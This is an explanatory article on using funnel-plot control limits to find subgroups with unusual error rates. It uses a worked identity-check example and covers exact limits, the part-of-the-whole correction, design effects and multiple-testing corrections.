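# Margin-of-error bands around an overall rate for finding subgroups with unusual error rates

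## Why subgroup error rates differ by chance, and what a funnel plot does about it

A margin-of-error band is a tool for screening the error rates of subgroups, such as age groups, nationalities or hospitals. An analyst takes the error rate of the whole sample, calculates how far a subgroup's rate could differ from it by chance, and draws limits at that distance above and below it. The analyst then looks more closely at any subgroup outside the limits. Statisticians have used such bands to compare hospitals for more than twenty years, usually in funnel plots. The same problem of chance variation arises whenever people ask whether a system fails some of its users more often than others.

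Take an identity check that sometimes rejects genuine customers. In this invented example it made 215 errors in 2,150 attempts, one attempt per person, so its overall rate (errors divided by attempts, all subgroups pooled) is 10%. The four subgroups differ a good deal:

| Subgroup | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 8 | 16.0% |
| B | 100 | 6 | 6.0% |
| C | 400 | 54 | 13.5% |
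| D | 1,600 | 147 | 9.2% |
| All | 2,150 | 215 | 10.0% |

In the last column, A's rate is more than two and a half times B's, but A had only three more errors than a 10% rate would give (eight among 50 people, instead of five). C's rate is lower than A's, but C had 14 more errors than the 40 that a 10% rate would give. Which of the two is more worth investigating depends on how much each rate would vary by chance if nothing were wrong.

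### Sampling error and the margin of error

Each subgroup has a true rate, the share of errors the system would make over an unlimited run of similar attempts. The true rate cannot be observed directly. The rates in the table come from limited samples, which usually contain a few more or a few fewer errors than the true rate implies, much as 50 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 25 heads. This difference is called sampling error, and its typical size is the standard error. The standard error shrinks slowly as the sample grows, halving only when the sample quadruples. At a true rate of 10%, it is about 4.2 percentage points for 50 people, 3 points for 100, 1.5 for 400 and 0.75 for 1,600.

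The margin of error is the standard error times a multiplier that the analyst picks. With a multiplier of 1.96, about 95% of samples land within the margin when the subgroup's true rate equals the overall rate. The edges of the band are called control limits, and the analyst flags any subgroup that falls outside them. A's margin is 8.3 points, so its band runs from 1.7% to 18.3% and its 16% lies inside. A system with a true rate of 10% would make eight or more errors among 50 people about one time in eight. C's margin is only 2.9 points, so its 13.5% lies outside its band. B and D are within their limits, so C is the only subgroup flagged, although its rate is the second highest in the table.

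The overall rate of 10% may even be a better guess at subgroup A's true rate than A's own 16%. *SureMap* (2024), a paper on measuring the performance of machine-learning models subgroup by subgroup, compares using each subgroup's own average with a pooled estimate that gives every subgroup the overall average. The pooled estimate is biased unless all the subgroups have the same true average, but it varies far less from sample to sample, so it can be more accurate when samples are small.

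### Why small subgroups fill both ends of a ranking

A ranked table doesn't account for any of this. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% for each of 40 subgroups, half with 50 people and half with 1,600. Each small subgroup has roughly a 12% chance of showing a rate of 16% or more, and an 11% chance of showing 4% or less, so about two of the 20 will land at each extreme. A subgroup of 1,600 would need 256 errors to reach 16%, when its true rate implies 160. That is eight standard errors away, so it practically never happens. If the 40 are ranked by error rate, small subgroups will fill the top and bottom of the table, with the large ones in the middle. Someone who looks only at the highest rates will conclude that the system fails small subgroups, and someone who looks only at the lowest will conclude the opposite with the same justification.

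People have made this mistake with real data, at some expense. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes a map of kidney cancer rates in US counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are mostly rural, lie in the Midwest, South and West, and are often next to each other. Both groups have small populations, so a single death can change a county's rate a lot. A county of 100 people with no cancer deaths is in the lowest group, and one death would move it to among the highest. Someone who looked only at the lowest rates might credit clean air and fresh food, but that wouldn't explain the high rates in similar counties nearby.

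A costlier example from Wainer concerns school size. In the late 1990s the Gates Foundation began to back small schools across the United States, and supporters pointed out that small schools were unusually common among the top performers. Wainer and a colleague, Harris Zwerling, checked the fifth-grade scores of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as expected if rank were unrelated to size, but so were nine of the 50 worst. Across all the schools, fifth-grade scores had no visible relation to size. In the eleventh grade, larger schools scored higher, so size can have a real effect beneath the chance variation, and looking only at the top of the ranking would have suggested the opposite effect.

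Rankings remain unreliable even when real differences exist. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, studied 52 British fertility clinics whose adjusted live birth rates ran from 4.9% to 23.7%, a spread much too wide for chance alone. They used each clinic's estimate and its uncertainty to draw 10,000 sets of plausible true rates, ranked the clinics in each set, and recorded the range of ranks that each clinic took. They could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter. Southmead General, with a success rate of 21.5%, stood near the top of the published order, but it had so few treatment cycles (82) that they could not confidently place it even in the top half. Clinics in the middle were hard to rank even when they were large. Bourne Hall had started 1,315 cycles, and its plausible ranks still ran from 15th to 36th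 from the bottom. Sheffield's rate fell by 4.2 points from one year to the next, a change within the range of chance, and the clinic dropped 22 places.

### From the control chart to the funnel plot

Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories, faced the same problem in manufacturing in the 1920s. He needed a way to tell when a process had gone wrong and when it was only varying as usual. He devised the control chart, which has a central line at the mean and a control limit on either side. Variation inside the limits has a common cause, meaning that it comes from the process itself and can be reduced only by changing the process. A point outside the limits suggests a special cause, something from outside the process that someone should look for.

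Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001), in *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons*, made the case for bringing this into health care, using signatures to explain the idea. Five signatures by the same person differ slightly, and it would be silly to rank them or demand an explanation for the worst. A sixth signature, which a co-author forged, clearly does need an explanation. Their medical examples included nine neonatal units with death rates from 15% to 28%. All nine units fell within the control limits despite this seemingly serious gap, and the paper found no grounds for acting against any one of them.

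The choice of limits depends on which mistake would do more harm: looking for a special cause that does not exist, or missing one that does. Widening the limits makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Shewhart set them at three standard deviations from the mean (for a rate, the relevant standard deviation is the standard error). With normally distributed data, a stable process will cross limits at two standard deviations about once in 22 points, and limits at three about once in 370. Mohammed and colleagues also preferred three for hospitals, partly because of what they called the health service's culture of blame, in which a false alarm can lead to the people closest to a failure being blamed for it.

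Their charts were hard to read, though. They plotted deaths against survivors on square-root paper, which turns the control limits into parallel lines. In *Funnel plots for institutional comparison* (2002), a letter to the journal *Quality and Safety in Health Care*, David Spiegelhalter objected that this layout was unintuitive, hid the actual event rates and gave only approximate limits. He proposed plotting each hospital's event rate on the vertical axis and its number of cases on the horizontal axis. The limits are then far apart on the left, where the small hospitals are, and narrow towards the overall rate on the right. These size-dependent limits form the funnel shape that gives the plot its name.

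Spiegelhalter's example was emergency readmission after treatment for a stroke in large acute and multi-service hospitals in England and Wales in 2000–01, where the overall rate was 7.4%. He drew limits around this rate at 95% and 99.9%, or roughly two and three standard deviations, and suggested treating the inner pair as an "alert" and the outer pair as an "alarm". Two hospitals stood out clearly, and the rest varied about as much as chance would produce. Smaller hospitals also seemed to have lower readmission rates, a pattern that a ranking would have hidden, but Spiegelhalter found no significant relation with volume after removing the two outlying hospitals. Under his scheme, subgroup C in the identity check would be an alert but not an alarm, since its rate is about 2.3 standard errors above the overall rate.

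The name causes some confusion because researchers had been drawing funnel plots since the 1980s for meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to software for drawing the hospital version, traces the shape to meta-analysis and the control limits to Shewhart's tradition. In meta-analysis, each point is a study, and the reader checks whether the cloud of points is lopsided. If small studies with disappointing results seem to be missing, they may not have been published. The hospital version plots every institution or subgroup as a point, and the reader looks for points outside the limits.

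England's health service now publishes both rankings and funnel plots. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* sorts hospital trusts, the bodies that run the hospitals, into four segments every quarter by average score. Between the first and second quarters of 2025/26, 32 trusts changed segment for reasons other than a rule about financial deficits. NHS England put the changes in score on a funnel plot with limits at 95% and 99.8%, and 24 of the 32 trusts had changes too small to count as significant. Nine other trusts had significant changes in score but stayed in the same segment, so more than half of the 17 significant changes did not lead to a change of segment.

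### What a flag means

A band shows whether a subgroup's rate would be surprising if its true rate were equal to the overall rate. About one in twenty subgroups with nothing unusual about them will fall outside the 95% limits by chance, so someone who screens a hundred of them should expect around five false flags. The 95% describes only these subgroups, so a flag does not mean there is a 95% chance that something is wrong.

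Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, saw little justification for comparing each institution with the average, "since the mean has no special status", and pointed out that two institutions can both be compatible with the mean and still differ significantly from each other. For example, two subgroups of 400 people each, with error rates of 7.5% and 12.5%, both lie inside a 95% band around 10%, yet the five-point gap between them is larger than chance would usually produce. The objection seems right for a parent choosing between two schools, who is better served by comparing them directly. But an auditor who wants to know whether a single system treats everyone alike has a reason to use the overall rate. If the system does treat everyone alike, every subgroup shares one true rate, and the overall rate is the best available estimate of it.

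An auditor should treat a flag as a reason to investigate. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter were willing to use rankings to pick out extreme institutions for further study, but not for "definitive judgments on individual institutions", and official practice with bands is similar. The August 2026 release of England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) compares each trust's deaths with the number expected for patients like its own. It lists 11 of 118 trusts as higher than expected and 8 as lower, and describes a high figure as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation. Five of the 11 high trusts had also been high a year earlier, and seven of the 8 low trusts had also been low. Chance is unlikely to explain so many repeats, but they do not show whether care was good or bad. For instance, some trusts have moved their records of same-day emergency care to a different database,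 which may raise their mortality figure without any change in care.

An investigation may well start with the records. When Mohammed and colleagues charted the prevalence of heart disease in a group of Birmingham general practices, they advised checking the practices above the limits for double counting and reviewing data collection at those below. The subgroup may also differ from the rest in ways that matter to the task. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a predictive model that does as well as possible for every subgroup will not generally perform equally well for all of them, because the data differ between subgroups. If one group of patients contains more borderline cases, the best possible model will make more errors on it. A flag on that group would correctly indicate a higher true error rate,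 but an accusation of unequal treatment could still be wrong.

A subgroup can have an unusual error rate and still not be flagged. If subgroup A's true rate were 16%, a sample of 50 would still put it inside the band about seven times in ten. A paper by Mohammed and colleagues contains a real example. It charted deaths after heart surgery on babies at English hospitals, including the Bristol Royal Infirmary, whose results later led to a public inquiry. The paper suggested that control charts could have provided a basis for action in 1987, yet on its chart for 1984–87 Bristol was inside the limits. Bristol crossed the upper limit only in the data for 1991–95.

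## How the limits are calculated and why they depend on subgroup size

The formula for the limits around the identity check's overall rate of 10% uses that rate, the size of the subgroup and the multiplier. It is based on a model in which every subgroup has the same true rate. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023) call this the common-mean model in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*.

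### From a single attempt to a pair of limits

Each attempt scores 1 if the system makes an error and 0 if it does not. If the true error rate is p, the average score is also p. An error scores 1 − p above the average and happens with probability p, while a correct result scores p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance is the average squared distance from the average score, so it equals p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). At an error rate of 10%, the variance is 0.09.

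The variances of independent attempts add up, so the number of errors in n attempts has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n to get a rate divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error. When n is large, the possible rates follow something close to a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The control limits are then

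p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n)

where z is the multiplier, 1.96 for 95% limits and 3.09 for 99.8% limits. For the identity check, √0.09 is 0.3, so the 95% margin is 58.8 percentage points divided by √n.

| Subgroup | People (n) | Error rate | Standard error | 95% margin | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 16.0% | 4.2 points | 8.3 points | 1.7% to 18.3% |
| B | 100 | 6.0% | 3.0 points | 5.9 points | 4.1% to 15.9% |
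| C | 400 | 13.5% | 1.5 points | 2.9 points | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| D | 1,600 | 9.2% | 0.75 points | 1.5 points | 8.5% to 11.5% |

The margin is smaller for larger subgroups because chance variations partly cancel out. D's number of errors can easily be 23 or 24 away from the expected 160, and A's only about four away from the expected five, but those differences are about 1.5% of D's 1,600 attempts and 8% of A's 50. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the subgroup's size, halving it takes four times the sample, as from B to C or from C to D. A margin of one percentage point would take about 3,460 people in every subgroup, more than the whole sample in the example.

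The margin also depends on the overall rate. For a subgroup with 400 attempts, the 95% margin is 4.9 percentage points at an overall rate of 50%, 2.9 points at 10% and 1.0 point at 1%. Although the band is narrowest at 1%, a subgroup's error rate would have to be almost double the overall rate to fall above it, compared with about 30% higher at an overall rate of 10%. This makes differences hard to detect in a system that seldom fails.

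Calculating the limits doesn't require the subgroup's own error rate. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) point out in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* that once the centre line is fixed, the analyst can draw the whole funnel before plotting any subgroups.

### Where the normal approximation fails

A normal curve is symmetrical and extends indefinitely in both directions, but error counts are whole numbers and cannot fall below zero. At an overall rate of 10%, the formula gives a lower 95% limit below zero for any subgroup of fewer than 35 people. At 1% this happens below about 380 people, and at 0.1% below about 3,840. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a guide to drawing such charts in the SAS statistics software, cuts the limits off at 0 and 1. A subgroup this small still cannot fall below its lower limit, even if it has no errors.

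The upper limit can also be too low. In a subgroup of 100 from a system with an overall error rate of 1%, one error is expected. The formula gives an upper limit of 2.95%, so three errors are enough for a flag. But a subgroup with a true rate of 1% will have three or more errors in about 8% of samples, roughly three times the 2.5% that should lie above a 95% band. This happens because the distribution of errors has a long right tail, which the symmetrical formula doesn't account for.

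SAS repeats a common rule that every subgroup should have more than five errors and more than five correct results. All four subgroups in the identity check pass, though B barely does. The subgroup of 100 at a 1% error rate falls far short, since 1% of 100 is only one error.

### Exact limits for a small subgroup

An analyst can use the binomial distribution instead of the normal curve. It gives the probability of each possible number of errors in a fixed number of independent attempts. For subgroup A, with 50 attempts and a true error rate of 10%, the chance of no errors is 0.9 to the 50th power, or 0.5%, and the chance of at most one error is 3.4%. The chance of nine or more errors is 5.8%, and the chance of ten or more is just under 2.5%.

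A 95% band should leave a 2.5% chance of a false flag on each side, but errors come in whole numbers, so no cutoff gives exactly 2.5%. *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* (Manktelow and Seaton, 2012) describes three ways the analyst can choose the limits. The chance on each side can be always below 2.5%, about 2.5% on average, or never below 2.5%.

The middle option resembles a procedure that Spiegelhalter and colleagues set out step by step. For A's upper limit, the analyst first finds the lowest number of errors whose cumulative probability exceeds 97.5%. That is nine, because A would make nine errors or fewer 97.55% of the time. The limit then lies between 8.5 and 9.5 errors, at a point that depends on how much of the probability of exactly nine errors (3.33%) is needed to get from the cumulative probability of eight (94.21%) to 97.5%:

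8.5 + (0.9750 − 0.9421)/0.0333 ≈ 9.49 errors, or 19.0%

The same steps give a lower limit of 1.19 errors, or 2.4%. Because neither limit is a whole number, no subgroup's error count can equal either one.

Forni and Gini (2011), in *Funnel plot for institutional comparison and the correction for multiple testing*, present software with a slightly different exact formula. Its limits lie half an error lower at both ends, at 8.99 and 0.69 errors for A. As a result, it is readier to flag high rates than low ones. Applied to subgroup A, the methods give these results:

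| Method | Errors that lead to a flag | Chance of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0, or 10 and more | 3.0% |
| Exact, always below 2.5% on each side | 0, or 10 and more | 3.0% |
| Exact, about 2.5% on average | 0 or 1, or 10 and more | 5.8% |
| Exact, never below 2.5% on each side | 0 or 1, or 9 and more | 9.2% |
| Exact, Forni and Gini's formula | 0, or 9 and more | 6.3% |

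A's eight errors are inside the limits under every method. But the chance of a false flag, shown in the last column, varies threefold even though all five bands are labeled "95%". "Exact" means only that the probabilities come from the binomial distribution.

Manktelow and Seaton note that their three methods never differ by more than one event. One error changes the rate by 0.06 percentage points in subgroup D and by two points in A, so the choice of method matters only for small subgroups or rare errors, where it can matter a good deal. When they applied the methods to deaths of very premature babies in the English East Midlands and Yorkshire, the strictest method flagged no local health bodies as high, the middle method flagged one, and the loosest flagged three. They suggest the middle method as a default and advise analysts to name their method before seeing the results.

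Studies calculate the limits in different ways. *Measuring the diagnostic management and follow‐up imaging for glioma patients*, a study of Belgian hospitals, takes its 95% limits directly from the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the binomial distribution. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, uses the looser method for the 95% limits and the stricter one for the 99.8% limits. This makes the inner band easier to cross and the outer one harder, which seems sensible if crossing the inner band prompts a closer look and crossing the outer one prompts action.

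When the overall rate is 1%, the simple formula is not always accurate enough, even for a subgroup of 100 cases. Forni and Gini compared the normal and exact curves at rates of 1%, 20% and 50% and found that they almost coincided above 100 cases. But in the subgroup of 100 described above, the normal limit is 2.95 errors and the exact limit by Spiegelhalter's procedure is 3.39, so three errors would fall outside the first limit and inside the second. Forni and Gini also doubt whether it makes sense to test a 1% rate on fewer than 100 cases at all. They are right to doubt it, because even with 100 cases only one error is expected, and neither zero errors nor two would be surprising.

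### Control limits and confidence intervals

Many charts show a confidence interval around each subgroup's rate instead of a band around the overall rate. The arithmetic is similar, but control limits are calculated from a true rate taken as known, 10% in the example, and show where the observed rate of a sample of a given size will probably fall. A confidence interval is calculated from an observed rate and gives a range of plausible values for the subgroup's unknown true rate.

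The band around the overall rate and a confidence interval around a subgroup's own rate can give different results for the same subgroup. Suppose the overall rate is 10% and a subgroup of 400 has 53 errors. Its rate of 13.25% is outside the band, which ends at 12.9%. The usual 95% confidence interval takes its standard error from the subgroup's own rate and runs from 9.9% to 16.6%. It includes 10%, so the subgroup would not look unusual to a reader using this interval. If the subgroup had 29 errors instead, its rate of 7.25% would be inside the band, but the confidence interval would run from 4.7% to 9.8% and exclude 10%.

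An interval based on the subgroup's own rate is wider than the band would allow when that rate is high and narrower when it is low, because p(1 − p) grows as p rises towards 50%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues consider the standard error at the target rate more appropriate for testing whether a hospital meets a target. The same reasoning holds for subgroups, since the analyst wants to know what would happen if nothing were wrong. Using the subgroup's own rate fails when the subgroup has no errors. The standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though 50 successful attempts, for example, would not prove that the system never fails.

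The Wilson interval avoids this defect. It consists of all the true rates whose control limits would contain the observed rate, so it includes 10% exactly when the subgroup's rate is inside the normal-approximation band around 10%. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, recommend a version of it for face verification, where error rates are often close to zero and the usual interval may miss the true rate much more often than it should.

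An auditor can use both the band and the confidence interval. The band is better for screening, but a flag alone gives little information about how large the difference is. C's confidence interval, about 10.2% to 16.8%, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from barely above the overall rate to two-thirds above it.

### When the subgroup is part of the overall rate

The simple formula treats the overall rate as known, but in an audit that rate is estimated from the same data and includes the subgroup's own errors. In the identity check, 54 of the 215 errors came from subgroup C. Including C moved the overall rate closer to C's own rate, so C's gap looked smaller than it was.

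Let N be the size of the whole sample, s the subgroup's observed rate and r the observed rate of everyone else. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by size:

p = (n/N)s + (1 − n/N)r

Subtracting this from s gives

s − p = (1 − n/N)(s − r)

Madansky, in *Part-Whole Comparisons of Means*, derives the same relation for averages of any kind. A subgroup's gap from the overall rate is always a fraction of its gap from everyone else, and that fraction gets smaller as the subgroup's share of the sample grows. Subgroup D makes up 74% of the sample. Its 9.2% rate is 3.2 points below the 12.4% rate of everyone else, but only 0.8 points below the overall rate.

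The standard error has to shrink too. If the subgroup and everyone else share one true rate, the variance of s − r is p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/(N − n)), because the two samples are separate and their variances add up. Multiplying by (1 − n/N)² gives the variance of the gap from the overall rate:

p(1 − p)(1/n − 1/N)

The corrected margin is the simple margin multiplied by √(1 − n/N). With this correction, comparing a subgroup with the overall rate is the same test as comparing it with everyone else. The gap and its standard error are both smaller by the same factor when the comparison is with the overall rate, so the gap is the same number of standard errors either way.

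| Subgroup | Share of sample | Gap from overall rate | Simple 95% margin | Corrected 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3% | +6.00 points | 8.32 points | 8.22 points |
| B | 4.7% | −4.00 points | 5.88 points | 5.74 points |
| C | 18.6% | +3.50 points | 2.94 points | 2.65 points |
| D | 74.4% | −0.81 points | 1.47 points | 0.74 points |

The correction barely changes the margins for A and B. It halves the margin for D, which was well inside the simple band but is outside the corrected one. The simple formula always gives too wide a margin for a subgroup that belongs to the sample, so the mistake it causes is failing to flag a subgroup that should be flagged. If the subgroup is half of the sample, the simple margin is 41% too wide.

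D's rate differs from the rate for everyone else because 400 of the 550 people outside D belong to C, which has an unusually high rate. D's rate is 9.2%, almost the same as the 9.3% for A and B combined. An investigation of D's flag should therefore start with C.

When two subgroups make up the whole sample, such as C and everyone else, the corrected test flags both or neither, because the gap between them is the same number of standard errors whichever side the analyst measures it from. The simple band can flag just one: it puts C 2.3 standard errors above the overall rate and the other 1,750 people only 1.1 below it, so C would be flagged and the rest would pass. With the correction, both are 2.6 standard errors away. If an audit flags women but not men, and nobody is in a third category, the auditor probably left the correction out.

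Statisticians in other fields have long used this correction. It is built into the limits that SAS gives for the analysis of means, which compares several groups with their joint average. NAEP's *t Test for Partly Overlapping Groups* (2009) describes a version for comparing a state's test scores with those of the whole nation, including that state, in the US National Assessment of Educational Progress. It multiplies the variance of the part by one minus twice the part's share of the whole, then adds the variance of the whole. When the part and the whole have the same true error rate, this again gives p(1 − p)(1/n − 1/N).

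In large samples, NAEP's formula and the subgroup-against-the-rest formula give different standard errors only when the true averages differ, because the extra terms cancel when the averages are equal. Madansky argues instead that NAEP's formula gives a larger standard error even when the true averages are equal. Madansky also advises against the test when the subgroup is more than 90% or less than 10% of the sample. The upper cut-off seems unnecessary, because the gap between the subgroup and overall averages shrinks along with its standard error. The lower cut-off would rule out testing A and B, but a wide margin already shows how little can be concluded from a small subgroup.

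Funnel plots for hospitals usually leave out the correction, which makes little difference. Spiegelhalter and colleagues treat the target as known without error. In their comparisons of 168 English hospital trusts, a trust of average size would be about 0.6% of the sample, and the correction would narrow its margin by 0.3%. The correction matters more in an audit that splits its users into two sexes or four age groups, because each group is typically a much larger share of the sample.

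### Repeated attempts by the same people

The formulas so far assume that attempts are independent. In tests of identity checks, people often make several attempts each, and someone whose face the system fails to recognise once is more likely than others to fail again, so four attempts by one person provide less information than one attempt by each of four people.

The within-person correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results of one person's attempts are. It is 0 if a person's failure on one attempt is no guide to the next, and 1 if each person either always fails or always succeeds. With m attempts, the variance of one person's number of errors has a part from the attempts themselves, mp(1 − p), and a part from the pairs of attempts that tend to go wrong together, m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p). Adding them gives

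mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups* (Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the false non-match rate, the share of genuine comparisons in which a biometric system fails to recognise the right person. The variance of the rate is p(1 − p)/n times the design effect, where n is now the number of attempts, so the margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

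Suppose that C's 400 attempts came from 100 people who tried four times each, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 400 attempts give about as much information as 210 independent ones. The simple 95% margin grows from 2.9 to 4.1 points. If everyone else also made four attempts with the same correlation, the part-of-the-whole correction reduces the margin to 3.7 points. C's gap of 3.5 points is within either margin, so C is no longer flagged. With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be 1.15 and C would still be flagged. Schuckers and colleagues used correlations from 0.05 to 0.45 in their simulations, chosen to cover estimates from earlier biometric data, so an auditor cannot safely assume that the effect is small.

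For the same average number of attempts, the design effect is larger when some people make more attempts than others. The m in the formula then becomes the sum of the squared numbers of attempts divided by the total number of attempts. If 75 of C's 100 people tried twice and the other 25 tried ten times, the average would still be four attempts, but m would be seven. At a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would rise from 1.9 to 2.8, because 25 people would supply 250 of the 400 attempts.

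Extra attempts per person soon add little. At a correlation of 0.3, one person's attempts can never count as more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent attempts. Going from four to eight attempts for the same 100 people would raise the effective sample from about 210 to 260. Recruiting another 100 people for four attempts each would instead raise it to about 420, with the same total number of attempts.

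Surveys also have design effects, because their samples are seldom simple random draws. Dover and Schopflocher (2011), in *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance*, plotted seat belt use in 70 areas of Alberta, Canada, with survey data that had a design effect of 3.8. They reduced the sample sizes to account for this, which made the limits almost twice as wide. Sometimes an analyst has only the published rates and standard errors. *Monitoring Digital Health Equity Across the Digital Front Door*, a study of how population groups in the United States use online health services, calculates an effective sample size from these as p(1 − p) divided by the squared standard error. For example, a rate of 10% with a standard error of two percentage points is as precise as one from 225 independent answers, however many people took part.

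The formula assumes that different people's results are independent, which is reasonable when each comparison involves one person. A test of how often a system mistakes one person for another compares pairs of people, and the same photograph may appear in many pairs, so their results may not be independent. Fogliato and colleagues therefore estimate the variance allowing for overlapping pairs before they calculate a Wilson interval.

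### Choosing the centre line

All the limits above are centred on the pooled rate, which weights each subgroup by its size. Forni and Gini's software uses this rate by default, but users can instead choose the unweighted mean of the subgroup rates or a value from outside the data.

For the identity check, the unweighted mean is 11.2%, because A's 16% counts as much as D's 9.2%. With simple 95% limits around this mean, C's 13.5% is within its upper limit of 14.3%, but D's 9.2% is below its lower limit of 9.6%. The same kind of limits around the pooled rate flagged C instead of D.

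The pooled rate is still the better choice for testing whether a system treats everyone alike, because it estimates a shared true rate more precisely. In the example, its standard error is 0.65 points, against 1.4 points for the unweighted mean, which depends heavily on the 50 people in A and the 100 in B. The unweighted mean has some appeal when subgroup sizes are an accident of recruitment. If D has 1,600 people only because they were easy to find, there is no obvious reason for their results to dominate the standard for everyone. But the unweighted mean gives a noisier centre line, and an auditor who uses it should not use limits that treat that line as known.

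A large subgroup can change the overall rate substantially. Suppose D had made 80 errors instead of 147, with the other subgroups unchanged. The overall rate would fall from 10% to 6.9%, and A's upper limit would fall from 18.3% to 13.9%. A's rate would still be 16% (8 errors among 50 people), but it would now be outside the band. A would be correctly flagged as having a rate that is hard to reconcile with the new overall rate, but it would be unclear whether the system works badly for A or unusually well for D. Comparing A with all the other subgroups combined would not settle this, because most of the people in them belong to D.

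An auditor could limit the pull by using the average of a chosen subset as the standard, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues mention as an option for hospitals. For example, the auditor could leave D out and check whether A, B and C are consistent with each other. It is best to choose the subset in advance, because leaving out whichever subgroup looks extreme makes the others look more alike than they are.

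Drawing the limits around an external target instead of the overall rate answers a different question. Dover and Schopflocher drew the same seat belt data twice, once around the provincial average of 88.9% and once around a target of 95%. The first chart shows which areas differ from the rest of the province, and the second shows which fall short of the target. Every area could miss the target, even though they cannot all be below their own average. Similarly, an identity check that failed half the users in every subgroup would produce no flags around its pooled rate, although it would be useless. If the check's contract allowed an error rate of 8%, the 10% in the example would itself be more than three standard errors too high. Limits around a target need no part-of-the-whole correction, because the subgroups' data were not used to set the target.

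A target calculated from a small amount of data has sampling error too. In 2004 the British government set out to halve the rate of bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics, and each English hospital trust got yearly targets based on its number of cases in 2003–04. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give the example of Taunton and Somerset, a trust that had 37 cases in 2002–03 but only 23 in the baseline year. It had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the next three years, much as before, and missed its target each time. The regulator allowed for chance in the yearly counts by passing any trust up to one standard deviation above its target. But it treated the target itself as exact, so a trust whose baseline count was low by chance had to meet a standard that its usual performance had never reached.

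## What changes when many subgroups are screened at once

Each subgroup an audit checks is another chance for a false flag. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false flag among all the subgroups screened.

### How false flags add up

Suppose every subgroup's true rate equals the overall rate and the G subgroups are independent. Each subgroup stays inside its 95% limits with probability 0.95, so all G stay inside with probability 0.95^G. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability that at least one subgroup falls outside its limits, is therefore 1 − 0.95^G. For 99.8% limits, it is 1 − 0.998^G.

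| Subgroups (G) | Expected false flags, 95% limits | Chance of at least one, 95% limits | Chance of at least one, 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 19% | 0.8% |
| 13 | 0.65 | 49% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% | 18% |
| 168 | 8.4 | Almost 100% | 29% |

An audit that sorts users into three genders, four ethnic groups and six age bands has 13 subgroups. By this formula, the chance of flagging at least one of them is about even, even if the system treats everyone alike. With 99.8% limits the chance is under 3%, but it rises again with a hundred or more subgroups.

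The 13 subgroups in this audit are not independent, because each user belongs to three of them. Bender and Lange (2001), in *Adjusting for multiple testing*, point out that there is no simple formula for the chance of at least one false flag when tests are correlated, since it depends on how they are correlated. For example, if two subgroups make up the whole sample, the part-of-the-whole correction flags both or neither, so the chance of a false flag is 5%, not the 9.75% given by the formula for independent tests. The expected number of false flags is easier to calculate, because averages add up whether or not the subgroups overlap. Twenty subgroups with 95% limits produce one false flag per audit on average. If the subgroups overlap a lot, false flags tend to occur together, so more audits have none and more have several.

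The last row of the table matches a real chart, in which Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted the change in MRSA infection rates at 168 English hospital trusts between 2006–07 and 2007–08. Sixteen trusts fell outside the 95% limits, compared with 8.4 expected by chance, and three fell outside the 99.8% limits, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance. Roughly half of the 16 flags could therefore be false, but probably no more than one of the three. The same reasoning applies to HealthGrades, an American rating service that gave hospitals one or five stars if they fell outside a 90% band. HealthGrades reported that 10% to 15% of hospitals fell at each end, compared with 5% expected by chance, so Spiegelhalter and colleagues concluded that between a third and a half of the hospitals given one or five stars were false positives.

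### Bonferroni and Šidák limits

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the subgroups. With four subgroups, the limits for each are set so that it would cross them by chance 1.25% of the time. The chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% however much the subgroups overlap.

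The Šidák correction starts from the formula for independent subgroups and solves it for the chance that each one may have. If that chance is a, then 1 − (1 − a)^G = 0.05, which gives a = 1 − 0.95^(1/G). For four subgroups this is 1.27%, barely more than Bonferroni allows. The multiplier is 2.50 under Bonferroni and 2.49 under Šidák, instead of 1.96. The identity check's margins, with the part-of-the-whole correction included, become:

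| Subgroup | Gap from overall rate | 95% margin | Bonferroni margin | Šidák margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6.00 points | 8.22 points | 10.47 points | 10.44 points |
| B | −4.00 points | 5.74 points | 7.32 points | 7.30 points |
| C | +3.50 points | 2.65 points | 3.38 points | 3.37 points |
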